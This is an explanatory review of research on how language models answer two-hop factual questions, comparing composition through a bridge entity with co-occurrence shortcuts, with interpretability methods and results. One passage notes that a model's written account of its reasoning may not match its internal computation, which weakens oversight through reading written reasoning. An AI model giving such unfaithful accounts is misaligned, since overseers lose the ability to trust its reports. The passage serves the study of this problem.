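# Shortcuts and Composition in Two-Hop Question Answering by Language Models

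## Two-hop questions and the two ways to answer them

A two-hop question is one whose answer depends on two facts, linked by an entity that the question does not name. For example, the answer to "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" depends on the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, but the question does not mention Texas. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can often answer such questions immediately, without writing out any intermediate steps.

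Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model might take the compositional route, recalling Texas internally and using it to find Austin. Or it might take the shortcut route, going from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas. Shortcuts are possible because Dallas and Austin often appear together in the text that models learn from. A model can also use both routes at once, as Anthropic researchers found when they traced the Dallas question through one of the company's models.

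Both compositional answers and shortcuts can be divided further. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, use the example of asking a model for the first letter of a banana's color. The model could answer compositionally by recalling yellow and taking its first letter, or by recalling several banana colors together (yellow, brown, green) and working out a letter for each in parallel. It could also take a shortcut, either by having "first letter of the color" already stored as an attribute of bananas or by relying on a loose statistical association between the words "banana", "color" and "letter" and the answer "y".

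Researchers usually write the facts as functions. A relation r1, here "the state containing", takes Dallas and returns Texas. A relation r2, "the capital of", takes Texas and returns Austin. In general, r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3, so the answer to the two-hop question is r2(r1(e1)). *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) calls e1 the head entity (Dallas), e2 the bridge entity (Texas) and e3 the answer entity (Austin). The first hop goes from e1 to e2, and the second goes from e2 to e3.

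The notation assumes that each relation has one answer. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, therefore uses only facts with a single or clearly best-known answer. Its running example is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula. The matching one-hop prompt, "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", has the same answer but needs only one fact. Many experiments depend on comparing such pairs.

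### What happens in one forward pass

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains how they work for readers with no background in the field. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns the token at each position into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, one layer after another. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers in each vector, so a ten-token question produces 480 hidden states.

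Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network (MLP). Attention lets each position draw on information from itself and earlier positions, but not later ones. In "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the hidden states at "Dallas" can therefore take in "capital" and "state", while those at "state" contain nothing about Dallas. The MLP works on each position separately. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) cites earlier evidence that models store facts mostly in the MLPs, with any one fact in a few neighboring layers. A model would use these MLPs to look up that Dallas is in Texas.

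After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to pick the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. To produce another, the model adds the new token to the text and runs again.

A model that replies "Austin" straight away has to do all of its work latently, meaning without writing out any intermediate step. If it takes the compositional route, both look-ups must happen in the right order within the passes that produce the answer. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". If the model stores the fact about the performer in layer 20 and the fact about John Lennon's wife in layer 10, the pass has already gone through layer 10 by the time the model finds Lennon.

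Writing the step down avoids the problem, because once the model has written "Dallas is in Texas", the next pass has "Texas" in its input and can use it from the first layer on. A stated chain is written reasoning that names the bridge entity, such as "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin".

### Reading a hidden state, and changing it

A readout is a method for translating a hidden state into words, since a person can't recognize Texas in a list of 1,600 numbers. The best-known readout is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. Unembedding normally happens only after the last layer. The logit lens applies it to earlier layers too, which gives a ranked list of the words the model would predict if it stopped at each layer. In GPT-2, the early layers tended to give nonsense or shallow guesses, the middle layers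 a fairly good guess, and the later layers refinements of that guess.

According to the post, the lens shows only part of the information the model carries. In one test, the model correctly repeated the word "plasma" from earlier in the text. The lens showed "plasma" only in the very last layers, although the model must have carried the word in some form before then. So the model may have recalled Texas even if "Texas" does not appear in a readout.

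Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to translate hidden states into words. The researcher takes a hidden state from one run and inserts it into a run on a different prompt, which is written to make the model describe what the hidden state contains. The prompt might show several words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, and then a placeholder. The researcher inserts the hidden state at the placeholder, and the model continues the pattern by naming what the state contains. This often works in early layers where the logit lens mostly fails. At the last word of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions moved over successive layers from Great Britain to the Great Depression before settling on Alexander.

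The method has its own weakness because the layers above the insertion point still run and can add information. A hidden state that contained only Dallas might be decoded as Texas because those layers did the look-up.

Even a perfect readout would not show whether the model used the bridge entity to reach its answer. Suppose that "Texas" shows up clearly in the middle layers while a model answers the Dallas question. Texas is closely associated with Dallas, so the model might recall it just as strongly when asked about the city's airport. "Texas" could be present in the hidden state but unused, while the model reaches "Austin" by the shortcut. Shalev and colleagues raise the same worry about the banana example, where "yellow" and "y" might both become active simply because both are associated with bananas. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which models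 retrieved the correct bridge entity but the higher layers often failed to use it.

Researchers test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing the model's internal activity and checking whether the answer changes. The bluntest such intervention is ablation, which overwrites part of that activity with zeros or an average value. If the model then stops answering correctly, that part mattered, but it could have mattered for many reasons, such as keeping track of the prompt's language.

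Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal activity, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting the activity in one part of the network with the saved version. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, that part carries information about the landmark. The information cannot be about grammar or language, since the prompts match in both. The researcher then repeats this for other parts of the network.

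A two-hop version might copy a hidden state from a question about the state containing Chicago into the Dallas run and check whether the answer becomes Springfield. But the copied hidden state may encode both Chicago and Illinois, in which case a switch to Springfield would not be evidence for either route.

A negative result needs even more care. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish between showing that a component is sufficient to restore an answer and showing that it is necessary to maintain it. When either of two components is enough to produce the answer, knocking out one changes nothing. So if both routes produce Austin, removing Texas could leave the answer intact even though the compositional route was working. Networks also contain backup components that become active only when something else fails. In one study these compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component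 looked much less important than it was.

### The compositionality gap

The standard measure of how well models combine facts predates most of this work on their internals. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues put together Compositional Celebrities, a set of 8,693 questions of 17 types. Fourteen of the types ask about the country where a celebrity was born, such as its capital, its calling code or its name in Japanese. The other three ask about the year of birth, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature that year. The researchers meant to pair well-known facts that were unlikely to have been written down together, but later checks found most of the celebrities and answers together in training text.

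Press and colleagues also asked about each of the two facts separately. The compositionality gap is how often a model gets the two-hop question wrong when it gets both single facts right. It excludes questions where the model gets either fact wrong, because a model that has never learned where a singer was born should not count as bad at combining facts.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) includes 20 two-hop chains, such as Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, got both single facts right for all 20 chains but answered only 12 of the two-hop questions correctly. The gap is (20 − 12) / 20, or 40%. When the same questions were worded differently, the model answered 14 correctly, which reduces the gap to 30%.

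Meta's Llama-3.2-1B missed one of the first-hop facts, so only 19 chains count for it. It answered 12 two-hop questions correctly. If all 12 are among those 19 chains, its gap is 7/19, about 37%. If one of the 12 belongs to the chain whose first fact it missed, the gap is 8/19, about 42%, and that correct answer probably came from a shortcut or a lucky guess.

Press and colleagues tested GPT-3, the OpenAI model family released in 2020. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, give the failure rate as about 40%. Bigger models did no better by this measure, a result that Mialon, Dessì and colleagues (2023) also report in their survey *Augmented Language Models*. The larger GPT-3 models answered more two-hop questions correctly, but their recall of single facts improved faster, so the gap did not narrow.

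Later models complicate that result. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found that the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model they tested to 39% in the largest. It did not improve between the models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). OpenAI's GPT-4o had a gap of 49%. The gap for o4-mini was 18%, but that model writes out reasoning before it answers, so the figure does not measure latent ability.

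These numbers are not directly comparable to Press's 40%, because they pool four tasks, only two of which involve recalling facts about the world (the others are arithmetic and translating antonyms), and the prompts were bare inputs and outputs instead of full questions. They also come from models from 2024 and 2025, which much stronger ones have since replaced. The gap does not seem to be inherent to transformers. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, closed it in a small model trained on artificial facts by changing only how those facts appeared in training.

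The measure can overcount both failures and successes at combining facts. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that one correct answer to a single-fact question does not show that the model can reliably produce the fact, so some apparent failures to combine facts may be failures of recall. A correct two-hop answer also counts as a success however the model reached it. For example, a model that has seen "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" in the same sentence can name the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower without identifying that country as France.

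### Why the route matters

Both routes correctly answer "Austin", but they can give different answers when a fact changes. Suppose Texas moved its capital to Houston and an engineer edited that single fact inside the model. On the compositional route, the model would now answer the Dallas question with "Houston". On the shortcut route, it would still answer "Austin", because the link from Dallas to Austin is stored separately and the edit didn't change it. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues conclude more generally that if models recall complex facts instead of inferring them, editing the basic facts will never be enough.

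The routes also differ in how well they handle unfamiliar questions. A model has to learn a separate shortcut for each pair of entities, and far less text links Austin with Muleshoe, a small town in the Texas Panhandle, than with Dallas. The compositional route needs only one new fact, that Muleshoe is in Texas.

Shortcuts can also produce wrong answers. Li and colleagues asked LLaMA-2-7B, an older Meta model, for the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia. Chinaglia was an Italian footballer, so the bridge entity is association football and the expected answer is England. The model answered Italy. The pattern of logit lens readings closely matched the one for a simpler question about Chinaglia's own home country.

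A model asked how it got to Austin may well write that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. This is a good argument for the answer, but it could be a wrong account of what happened inside the network, and a reader couldn't tell from the wording. Balesni and colleagues study two-hop questions because of a related problem. People hope to oversee AI systems by reading their written reasoning, but that works less well if a model can do the important steps without writing them.

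Checking the explanation against the computation assumes that there is only one route to the answer. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues expect that a prediction may draw on several pathways at once, from shallow word association to proper two-hop reasoning, and that the pathway they set out to detect may not contribute the most.

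## How a model composes two facts through the bridge entity

A model that composes the two facts does so mainly at two positions in the question. In "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the phrase "the state containing Dallas" describes Texas, and "Dallas" is the first position where the model can attend to the whole phrase. Early layers retrieve Texas there. Attention then carries information about Texas to the end of the question, where later layers use it to retrieve Austin as the answer.

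Most of the evidence for this account comes from open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Much stronger models exist now, and they may compose the two facts differently.

### Testing the two hops separately

In the February 2024 paper with the "Superstition" example, Yang and colleagues looked for each hop in Meta's LLaMA-2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built a dataset called TwoHopFact from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It has 45,595 two-hop prompts, each paired with the matching one-hop prompt, and covers 52 types of question, such as "mother of song's singer" and "president of anthem's country".

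For the first hop, they needed a number for how strongly the model recalls Stevie Wonder when it processes "the singer of 'Superstition'". Their entity recall score applies the logit lens to the hidden state at the last word of that description:

entity recall = log softmax(LayerNorm(x) W)_b

Here x is the hidden state after a given layer, LayerNorm rescales it, W is the model's unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The subscript b refers to the first token of the bridge entity's name. If the probability of that token rises from 1% to 2%, the entity recall score rises from −4.6 to −3.9.

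The score means little on its own, so the researchers compared it across prompts. In the entity substitution test, they replaced "Superstition" with another song, such as "Thriller", and checked whether Stevie Wonder's score was higher with the original song. But the title "Superstition" might raise his score regardless of the relation in the prompt. The relation substitution test therefore keeps the song and changes the relation, for example from "the singer of 'Superstition'" to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". A higher score with the original wording suggests that the model used the word "singer" as well as the title.

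A model that never performed the first hop would pass either test about half the time by chance. At its best layer, the 7B model passed the entity test on 71% of prompts and the relation test on 63%. The 70B model reached 78% and 76%. Some of the 7B model's success on the entity test may come from association with the song title alone, since the model did noticeably worse when the title stayed the same.

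These rates overstate how often the first hop takes place, because they include prompts that pass by chance. If the hop always led to a pass and the other prompts passed half the time, a pass rate of 71% would mean that the hop took place in 42% of prompts (42% plus half of the other 58%).

The second hop is harder to test. If the model uses Stevie Wonder to find the answer, then recalling him more strongly should bring its response closer to the one it gives when the prompt names him. Yang and colleagues measured closeness with a consistency score, which compares the model's predictions for "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and "The mother of Stevie Wonder is":

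consistency = −½ H(p2, p1) − ½ H(p1, p2), where H(q, p) = −Σ p_i log q_i

Here p2 and p1 are the model's probabilities for every possible next token after the two-hop and one-hop prompts, respectively. H is the cross-entropy, which is large when tokens that are likely after one prompt are unlikely after the other. Averaging both directions treats the two prompts equally, and the minus signs make a higher score mean closer agreement. The score can be high even when the answer is wrong. If a model has stored the wrong name for Stevie Wonder's mother and gives that name for both prompts, it has still used what it stored about him.

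The researchers then shifted the hidden state very slightly in the direction that raises the entity recall score fastest, and checked whether consistency also rose. In symbols, they replaced the hidden state x with x + α∇R(x), where R is the entity recall score and α sets the size of the shift, and checked whether the derivative of consistency with respect to α was positive at α = 0. If a model doesn't use the bridge entity, consistency should rise about half the time, as it did in a model with random parameters. In the trained models, consistency rose 64% (7B), 65% (13B) and 61% (70B) of the time at their best layers.

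A prompt counted as evidence for the whole route only if it passed a first-hop test and the second-hop test at the same layer. The baseline is 25%, because each test has a 50% chance of being passed at random. The 7B model reached 46% with entity substitution and 38% with relation substitution, and the paper's summary figure of about 40% comes from these two results.

The results are evidence that each hop happens more often than chance, but not that the two hops tend to happen on the same prompts. If passing one test were independent of passing the other, the 7B model's best rates of 71% and 64% would multiply to a combined rate of 45%, almost exactly what the researchers found. This comparison is rough because the best rates come from different layers.

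Results also vary widely by type of question, which the averages don't show. For one type, about national anthems, the 13B model passed both tests on 82% of prompts with either kind of substitution. The paper reports strong evidence for the full route in up to 23% of types (12 of 52), "occurring in more than 80% of the cases". However, the threshold for that 23% was a combined pass rate of 64% (80% × 80%).

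Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. Yang and colleagues link this to Press and colleagues' finding that, as models grow, recall of single facts improves faster than the ability to combine them. The first hop is much like recalling a single fact, so a model that stores more facts should be better at it. The second hop also requires the bridge entity to reach layers that can look up a fact about it, and extra parameters don't guarantee that. The researchers suggest that the architecture or training may be the cause, but they tested neither explanation.

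Their method could also miss reasoning that does occur. It tests one layer at a time, although the effect of the first hop could spread to other layers, and it covers only one of the pathways a model might use. They therefore describe their figures as a possible lower bound.

### Where each hop happens

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers that carry out each hop. They wrote 82,020 two-hop prompts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and tested six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. To reduce shortcuts, they removed any prompt that a model could still answer without the entity or the first relation. For example, they dropped the "Imagine" prompt if the model answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or to "The spouse of Imagine is".

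They then compared prompts that a model answered correctly with prompts that it got wrong despite knowing both facts. For both groups, they used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity (John Lennon) at the head entity ("Imagine") and for the answer entity (Yoko Ono) at the last word of the prompt ("is"). They found the bridge entity at the head entity's position in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. They found the answer entity at the last word in 71% to 86% of correctly answered prompts. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable.

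| Model | Total layers | Bridge entity, correct prompts | Bridge entity, failed prompts | Answer entity, correct prompts | Answer entity, failed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
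| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

In every model, the bridge entity became readable before the answer entity. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same order for two-hop questions from a different dataset, but on questions with three or four hops, the answer often became readable before a bridge entity. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity became readable at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1, several layers earlier than Biran and colleagues found in the same model. The exact layers therefore seem to depend on the questions, even when the order stays the same. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that small models trained from scratch also look up bridge entities layer by layer.

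These early readings seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, whose entity test gave its clearest result for LLaMA-2 7B in the last layer. The difference comes largely from the readout methods. Biran and colleagues found that Patchscopes could often decode the bridge entity from early hidden states even when it was not among the logit lens's top words. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, reports an extreme case. Using facts that Qwen2.5-7B could state correctly, Shi applied the logit lens at the last word of the description and found the bridge entity among the top ten words at most 0.1% of the time across layers 8 to 26.

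Patchscopes may instead place the first hop earlier than it happened, because the layers above the insertion point could do the look-up themselves.

The information also has to travel from "Imagine" to "is". Biran and colleagues blocked attention between those two positions, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the model lost the correct answer. They also looked for signs of Lennon at "is". At least one of these methods detected a transfer in 78% to 97% of correctly answered prompts, mostly in the middle layers. But the blocking experiment can't distinguish composition through Lennon from a shortcut between "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, because both require information to travel between the two positions.

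Shi's interventions are better evidence that the second hop uses the bridge entity. The questions describe the bridge entity indirectly, for example as "the country of citizenship of" a named person. Shi took the hidden state that a model produces for "Japan" in "This is about Japan" and inserted it at the last word of the description. When the inserted state matched the true bridge entity, second-hop accuracy rose from 3–6% to 20–26%. Naming the entity in the question gave 22–34%, so the insertion recovered most of the gain from naming it.

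The insertion worked only in roughly layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B and layers 6 to 12 of the newer Qwen3-8B. Once the bridge entity was in place, though, the model kept using it in much later layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, cutting off attention to the bridge position made the answers worse unless Shi made the cut at layer 24 or later.

Shi also tested whether the identity of the inserted entity mattered. After fine-tuning models on new facts, such as a change in someone's citizenship, Shi asked two-hop questions that depended on those facts. Inserting the new country at the bridge position raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from between 21% and 28% to about 55%, while inserting the old country or an unrelated entity gave at most 20%. The later computation therefore depends on which entity it receives. These experiments don't show how often models produce the right entity themselves,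 because Shi supplied it.

### When the first hop finishes too late

Biran and colleagues propose that models able to answer each hop separately often fail on the two-hop prompt because they retrieve the bridge entity only after the layers that could look up the second fact.

The timing data only partly support this idea. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity became readable three layers later on failed prompts than on correct ones. The delay was about two layers in LLaMA 3 70B, one in Pythia 12B, and only 0.2 in LLaMA 2 7B. In the other two models, the bridge entity became readable slightly earlier on failed prompts.

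Biran and colleagues tested the idea more directly with an intervention called back-patching. They run the model on a prompt and save the hidden state at one position after a late layer. Then they rerun the prompt and insert the saved state at the same position in an earlier layer. For example, they might take the state at "is" after layer 20 and insert it at layer 8. If the saved state contains Lennon, the layers from 8 onward have a chance to look up Lennon's wife.

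Back-patching adds no new information to the model, and the researchers don't need to know the bridge entity to use it. They tried it at the head entity and at the last word of the prompt. Depending on the model and position, it corrected the answers to between 32% and 66% of failed prompts. For LLaMA 3 70B, the largest model, it corrected 57% at the head entity and 58% at the last word.

In those figures, a prompt counts as repaired if any pair of layers produced the correct answer. A 32-layer model has up to 496 pairs, so a few repairs could be luck. The 80-layer model has over 3,000, which may have helped it reach a higher rate than the other LLaMA models. Back-patching kept 100% of correct answers correct because, under the same rule, each prompt needed only one pair that left the answer correct.

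The locations of the repairs are hard to explain by luck alone. In LLaMA 2 13B, repairs at the last word came mainly from moving upper-layer states to much lower layers, which gives the second hop more layers to work with. Repairs at the head entity came mostly from states in the lower layers, where the first hop happens, and inserting those states near the top of the network did not work. But in three of the six models, more than half of the failures could not be repaired at the last word with any pair of source and target layers, so the second hop starting too late may not be the only problem.

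Back-patching is currently a tool for studying models rather than improving them, because a user would need to know which layers to choose before knowing the answer. Biran and colleagues expect written reasoning to work far better in practice.

The late-bridge account may also explain why larger models do not gain much on the second hop. They seem to use many of their extra layers before completing the first hop. The bridge entity became readable about 28% of the way through LLaMA 3 8B and 34% of the way through LLaMA 3 70B. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports a similar pattern in Qwen models. Layers from a shallow model and a deeper one matched best at the same relative depth, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers.

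### Word order and competition from the bridge entity

The prompts described so far put the head entity after the relations, as in "the spouse of the performer of Imagine". In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) studied the opposite order, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The bridge entity is Mozart's mother, Maria, and the correct answer is his father, Leopold.

The order in "Mozart's mother's spouse" is harder because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state at "Mozart" therefore contains neither relation, whereas in "the spouse of the mother of Mozart" it can already include both. The model can't identify the bridge entity, Maria, until it reaches "mother", where it still has no information about "spouse".

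Yu and colleagues traced how LLaMA-2 7B recalls a single fact in this word order. At "Mozart", lower layers (mostly 7 to 20) gather many facts about him, including the names of both parents. At the relation word and the end of the prompt, deeper layers (mostly 20 to 31) select the fact that fits the relation. To answer a two-hop prompt, the model must go through this sequence twice, but Maria becomes available at "mother" only near the top of the network.

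To see what goes wrong, the researchers compared the model's preference for three possible answers on 568 prompts in which all three entities were people. The model favored the correct answer, such as Leopold, in 52.3% of cases and the bridge entity, such as Maria, in 42.4%. In the remaining 5.3%, it favored the answer it would reach by ignoring the first relation, which here is Mozart's wife, Constanze. Shi found that models fine-tuned on new facts also named the bridge entity by mistake, in 25% to 56% of their wrong answers to two-hop questions about those facts.

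This changes the late-bridge account somewhat. In the failed cases, the last position drew on information about Maria at around layer 28, leaving only the final few layers to retrieve her husband's name. Those layers contained some of the necessary knowledge and raised the probability of "Leopold", but they raised the probability of "Maria" more. The model therefore answered with the bridge entity even though it had partly completed the second hop.

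The proposed remedy, back attention, gives lower layers access to information from higher ones. Ordinary attention compares and combines hidden states from the same layer. Back attention runs the model once, lets a lower layer draw on the higher-layer states from that run, and then runs the model again with the result added. Its output is:

B = softmax(h_s W_q (h_t W_k)ᵀ / √d) h_t W_v W_o

Here h_s contains the hidden states at the lower layer and h_t those from the higher layers. The four W matrices are learned, and d is the dimension of the vectors being compared. The softmax term sets the weight of each higher-layer state, and the rest of the formula combines those states into an update for the lower layer. Back-patching moves one chosen state between two chosen layers, whereas back attention learns which positions and layers to draw on. On the Mozart prompt, Yu and colleagues found that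 back attention had learned to bring information from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" to layer 6 at the last word.

Five existing models scored much higher after a back attention component was added. On prompts from Biran and colleagues' dataset, accuracy rose from 11.5% to 47.8% for Llama 3 8B and from 3.9% to 34.6% for Qwen2.5-14B. However, Yu and colleagues trained the component on reasoning tasks and compared the results with models without that training, so some of the gain may come from learning the question format or the facts themselves. A comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data would help separate these effects.

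A smaller experiment avoids part of this problem because the researchers trained every model from scratch on the same sums. A one-layer transformer scored 83.8%, a two-layer transformer 92.5%, and a one-layer transformer with back attention 93.8%. Adding back attention helped about as much as adding a second layer, and the resulting model had only 56.7% of the two-layer model's parameters. However, the task was arithmetic, not factual recall. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, running hidden states through the same layers twice also helped small models combine facts.

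### Does the second hop need the later layers?

Csordás and colleagues found no sign that Llama 3.1 70B uses more depth for questions with more hops. They skipped layers and measured how much the later computation changed. The second half of the layers had little effect on later tokens. These results are evidence against the idea that each hop uses a deeper part of the network, because in that case questions with more hops should rely more on later layers.

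The test Csordás and colleagues used may not have been well suited to finding a second hop. It measured a layer's effect on later tokens, but according to Biran and colleagues, the second hop happens at the end of the question, as the model produces the next token. The test would therefore miss much of that work. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) notes that Csordás and colleagues also averaged their results over all the tokens in the answer. Averaging could hide extra depth at the token where the model settles on an answer.

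The results may also be compatible. Biran and colleagues found that when the models answered correctly, the answer entity became readable by about the midpoint of the network in all six. Both hops could therefore fit into the first half, leaving the second half to refine the prediction. That would make Yu and colleagues' word order especially difficult, because the bridge entity appears at "mother" only in the last layers, after the layers that do most of the computation for later positions.

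## How co-occurrence in training text creates shortcuts

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text, and shortcuts can form as a by-product. Texts that mention Dallas often go on to mention Austin, in sentences about flights, football games or the drive between the two cities. Each time, training shifts the model's parameters slightly to make "Austin" more likely after "Dallas". Few of these sentences call Austin the capital of Texas, and many don't mention Texas at all. But after many such sentences, a question that contains "Dallas" and asks for a capital may be enough to make the model answer "Austin". Co-occurrence is the most obvious source of shortcuts, but a model may also be able to go straight from head to answer without having seen the pair together.

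### Shortcuts from the head entity and from the relation

Two different shortcuts can lead a model to answer "the United States" to the question "What is the country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO?" A subject-object shortcut relies on the head entity, because Twitter and the United States often appear together. A relation-object shortcut relies on the rest of the question. If "country of citizenship" often appears near "United States", the model can guess that country whatever the company. Changing the company to Spotify would help distinguish them, since a relation-object shortcut would still give the United States, while a subject-object shortcut would more likely give Sweden.

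In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues tested both kinds of shortcut on single facts. They used 32 BERT-type models, an older design that fills in a blank in a sentence. For "Barack Obama was born in ___", a subject-object shortcut gives Chicago, the place that appears most often with Obama in the training text. For "Daria debuted on ___", a relation-object shortcut gives MTV, the network that appears most often with "debuted on". MTV is right for *Daria*, but the same shortcut would give MTV for any other show.

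Frequent pairs often reflect true facts, so a match between counts and answers doesn't show that the counts caused the answers. The researchers therefore measured how much more often the model chose each subject's most frequent partner than the second most frequent. They included sentences for which the frequent partner was a bad answer, such as "Paris is not the capital of", which the model completes with "France".

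In BERT-base, being the subject's most frequent partner raised an object's chance of selection by 18.5 percentage points. This subject-object effect was larger than the relation-object effect (12.4 points) and the effect of the exact sentence appearing in the training data (3.0 points). A model that always answered correctly would have scored 0.2 on the subject-object test, so correct recall can't explain the result. In a version of RoBERTa that the researchers trained themselves, the relation-object effect was larger than the subject-object effect (16.6 points against 5.8).

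The effects also depended heavily on the relation. Averaged over 25 versions of BERT, the subject-object effect for "capital of" was 58 points and the relation-object effect was 0.4. The relation-object effect was 50 points for music genres but almost zero for country of citizenship, so these models did not simply guess a common country when asked about citizenship. All these figures are estimates from existing models, not from retraining with altered text, and they depend on the assumption that the researchers accounted for everything that influences both the counts and the answers.

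Earlier tests supplied the facts in the prompt. One of them, HotpotQA, was meant to require information from two paragraphs, but Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, found that a model reading one paragraph at a time scored 67 out of 100, close to the best systems at the time. Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, found that a model scoring each sentence separately could locate the answer for more than half of the questions in HotpotQA and a similar test, WikiHop.

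### How often the head and answer appear together

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, looked for subject-object shortcuts in questions that combine several facts. They took 3,000 questions from MQuAKE, a dataset for testing models after researchers have changed some of the models' stored facts, with equal numbers of two-, three- and four-hop questions. For each question, they counted how often the head entity and the answer appear in the same paragraph, both in Wikipedia and in a sample of about 10 billion tokens from Dolma, a public collection of training text.

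More than two thirds of the pairs appeared together at least once in Wikipedia, and some did so over 10,000 times. Twitter and the United States appeared together 35,435 times in Wikipedia and 205,862 times in the Dolma sample. Nick Rimando, an American soccer goalkeeper, and London never appeared together in either collection. London is the answer to a question about the capital of the country that invented the sport in which Rimando's position exists. The correlation between the Wikipedia and Dolma counts was 0.74, so Wikipedia is a reasonable stand-in for training text that companies don't publish.

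Raw co-occurrence counts are a crude measure of how strongly a model links two entities. The United States appears alongside so many entities that its high count with Twitter is unsurprising. The count for Fanta and Atlanta, 25,834 in Wikipedia, looks too high for a soft drink and may include matches inside words such as "fantasy". Still, shortcuts were possible for most of the questions, so some later tests leave out pairs that appear together.

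### Comparing the neurons behind each answer

To find out whether a model used these links, Ju and colleagues compared the neurons that mattered for each full question with those that mattered for its single facts. A neuron here is one of the numbers that an MLP computes on the way to its output. Their method comes from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, who gave each neuron a score for its contribution to the correct answer:

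Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's usual value, and P(αw̄) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron is set to a fraction α of that value. The integral adds up the small changes in this probability as α rises from 0 to 1. For a single neuron, the total is P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much the probability of the correct answer falls when the neuron is set to 0. The researchers approximate the integral in 20 steps.

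Some high-scoring neurons might respond to grammar or wording, so Dai and colleagues kept only those that scored highly across several phrasings of the same fact. They called these knowledge neurons and found about four per fact in BERT. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%.

Ju and colleagues applied the scoring method to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and calculated an overlap:

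O = |N_single ∩ N_multi| / |N_single|

N_single is the set of neurons important for the single-fact questions, and N_multi is the set important for the full question. If 100 neurons are important for the single-fact questions and 4 of them are also important for the full question, the overlap is 4%. Ju and colleagues reason that a model that composes the single facts should reuse the neurons for those facts, so they treat low overlap as a sign of a shortcut.

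They split the questions into those with rare pairs, which co-occur at most 10 times in Wikipedia, and those with frequent pairs, which co-occur more than 10 times. They also compared direct answers with answers given after written reasoning.

| Head and answer in Wikipedia | Overlap, direct answer | Overlap, after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Rare pairs (10 or fewer) | 3.41% | 3.61% |
| Frequent pairs (more than 10) | 2.89% | 3.46% |

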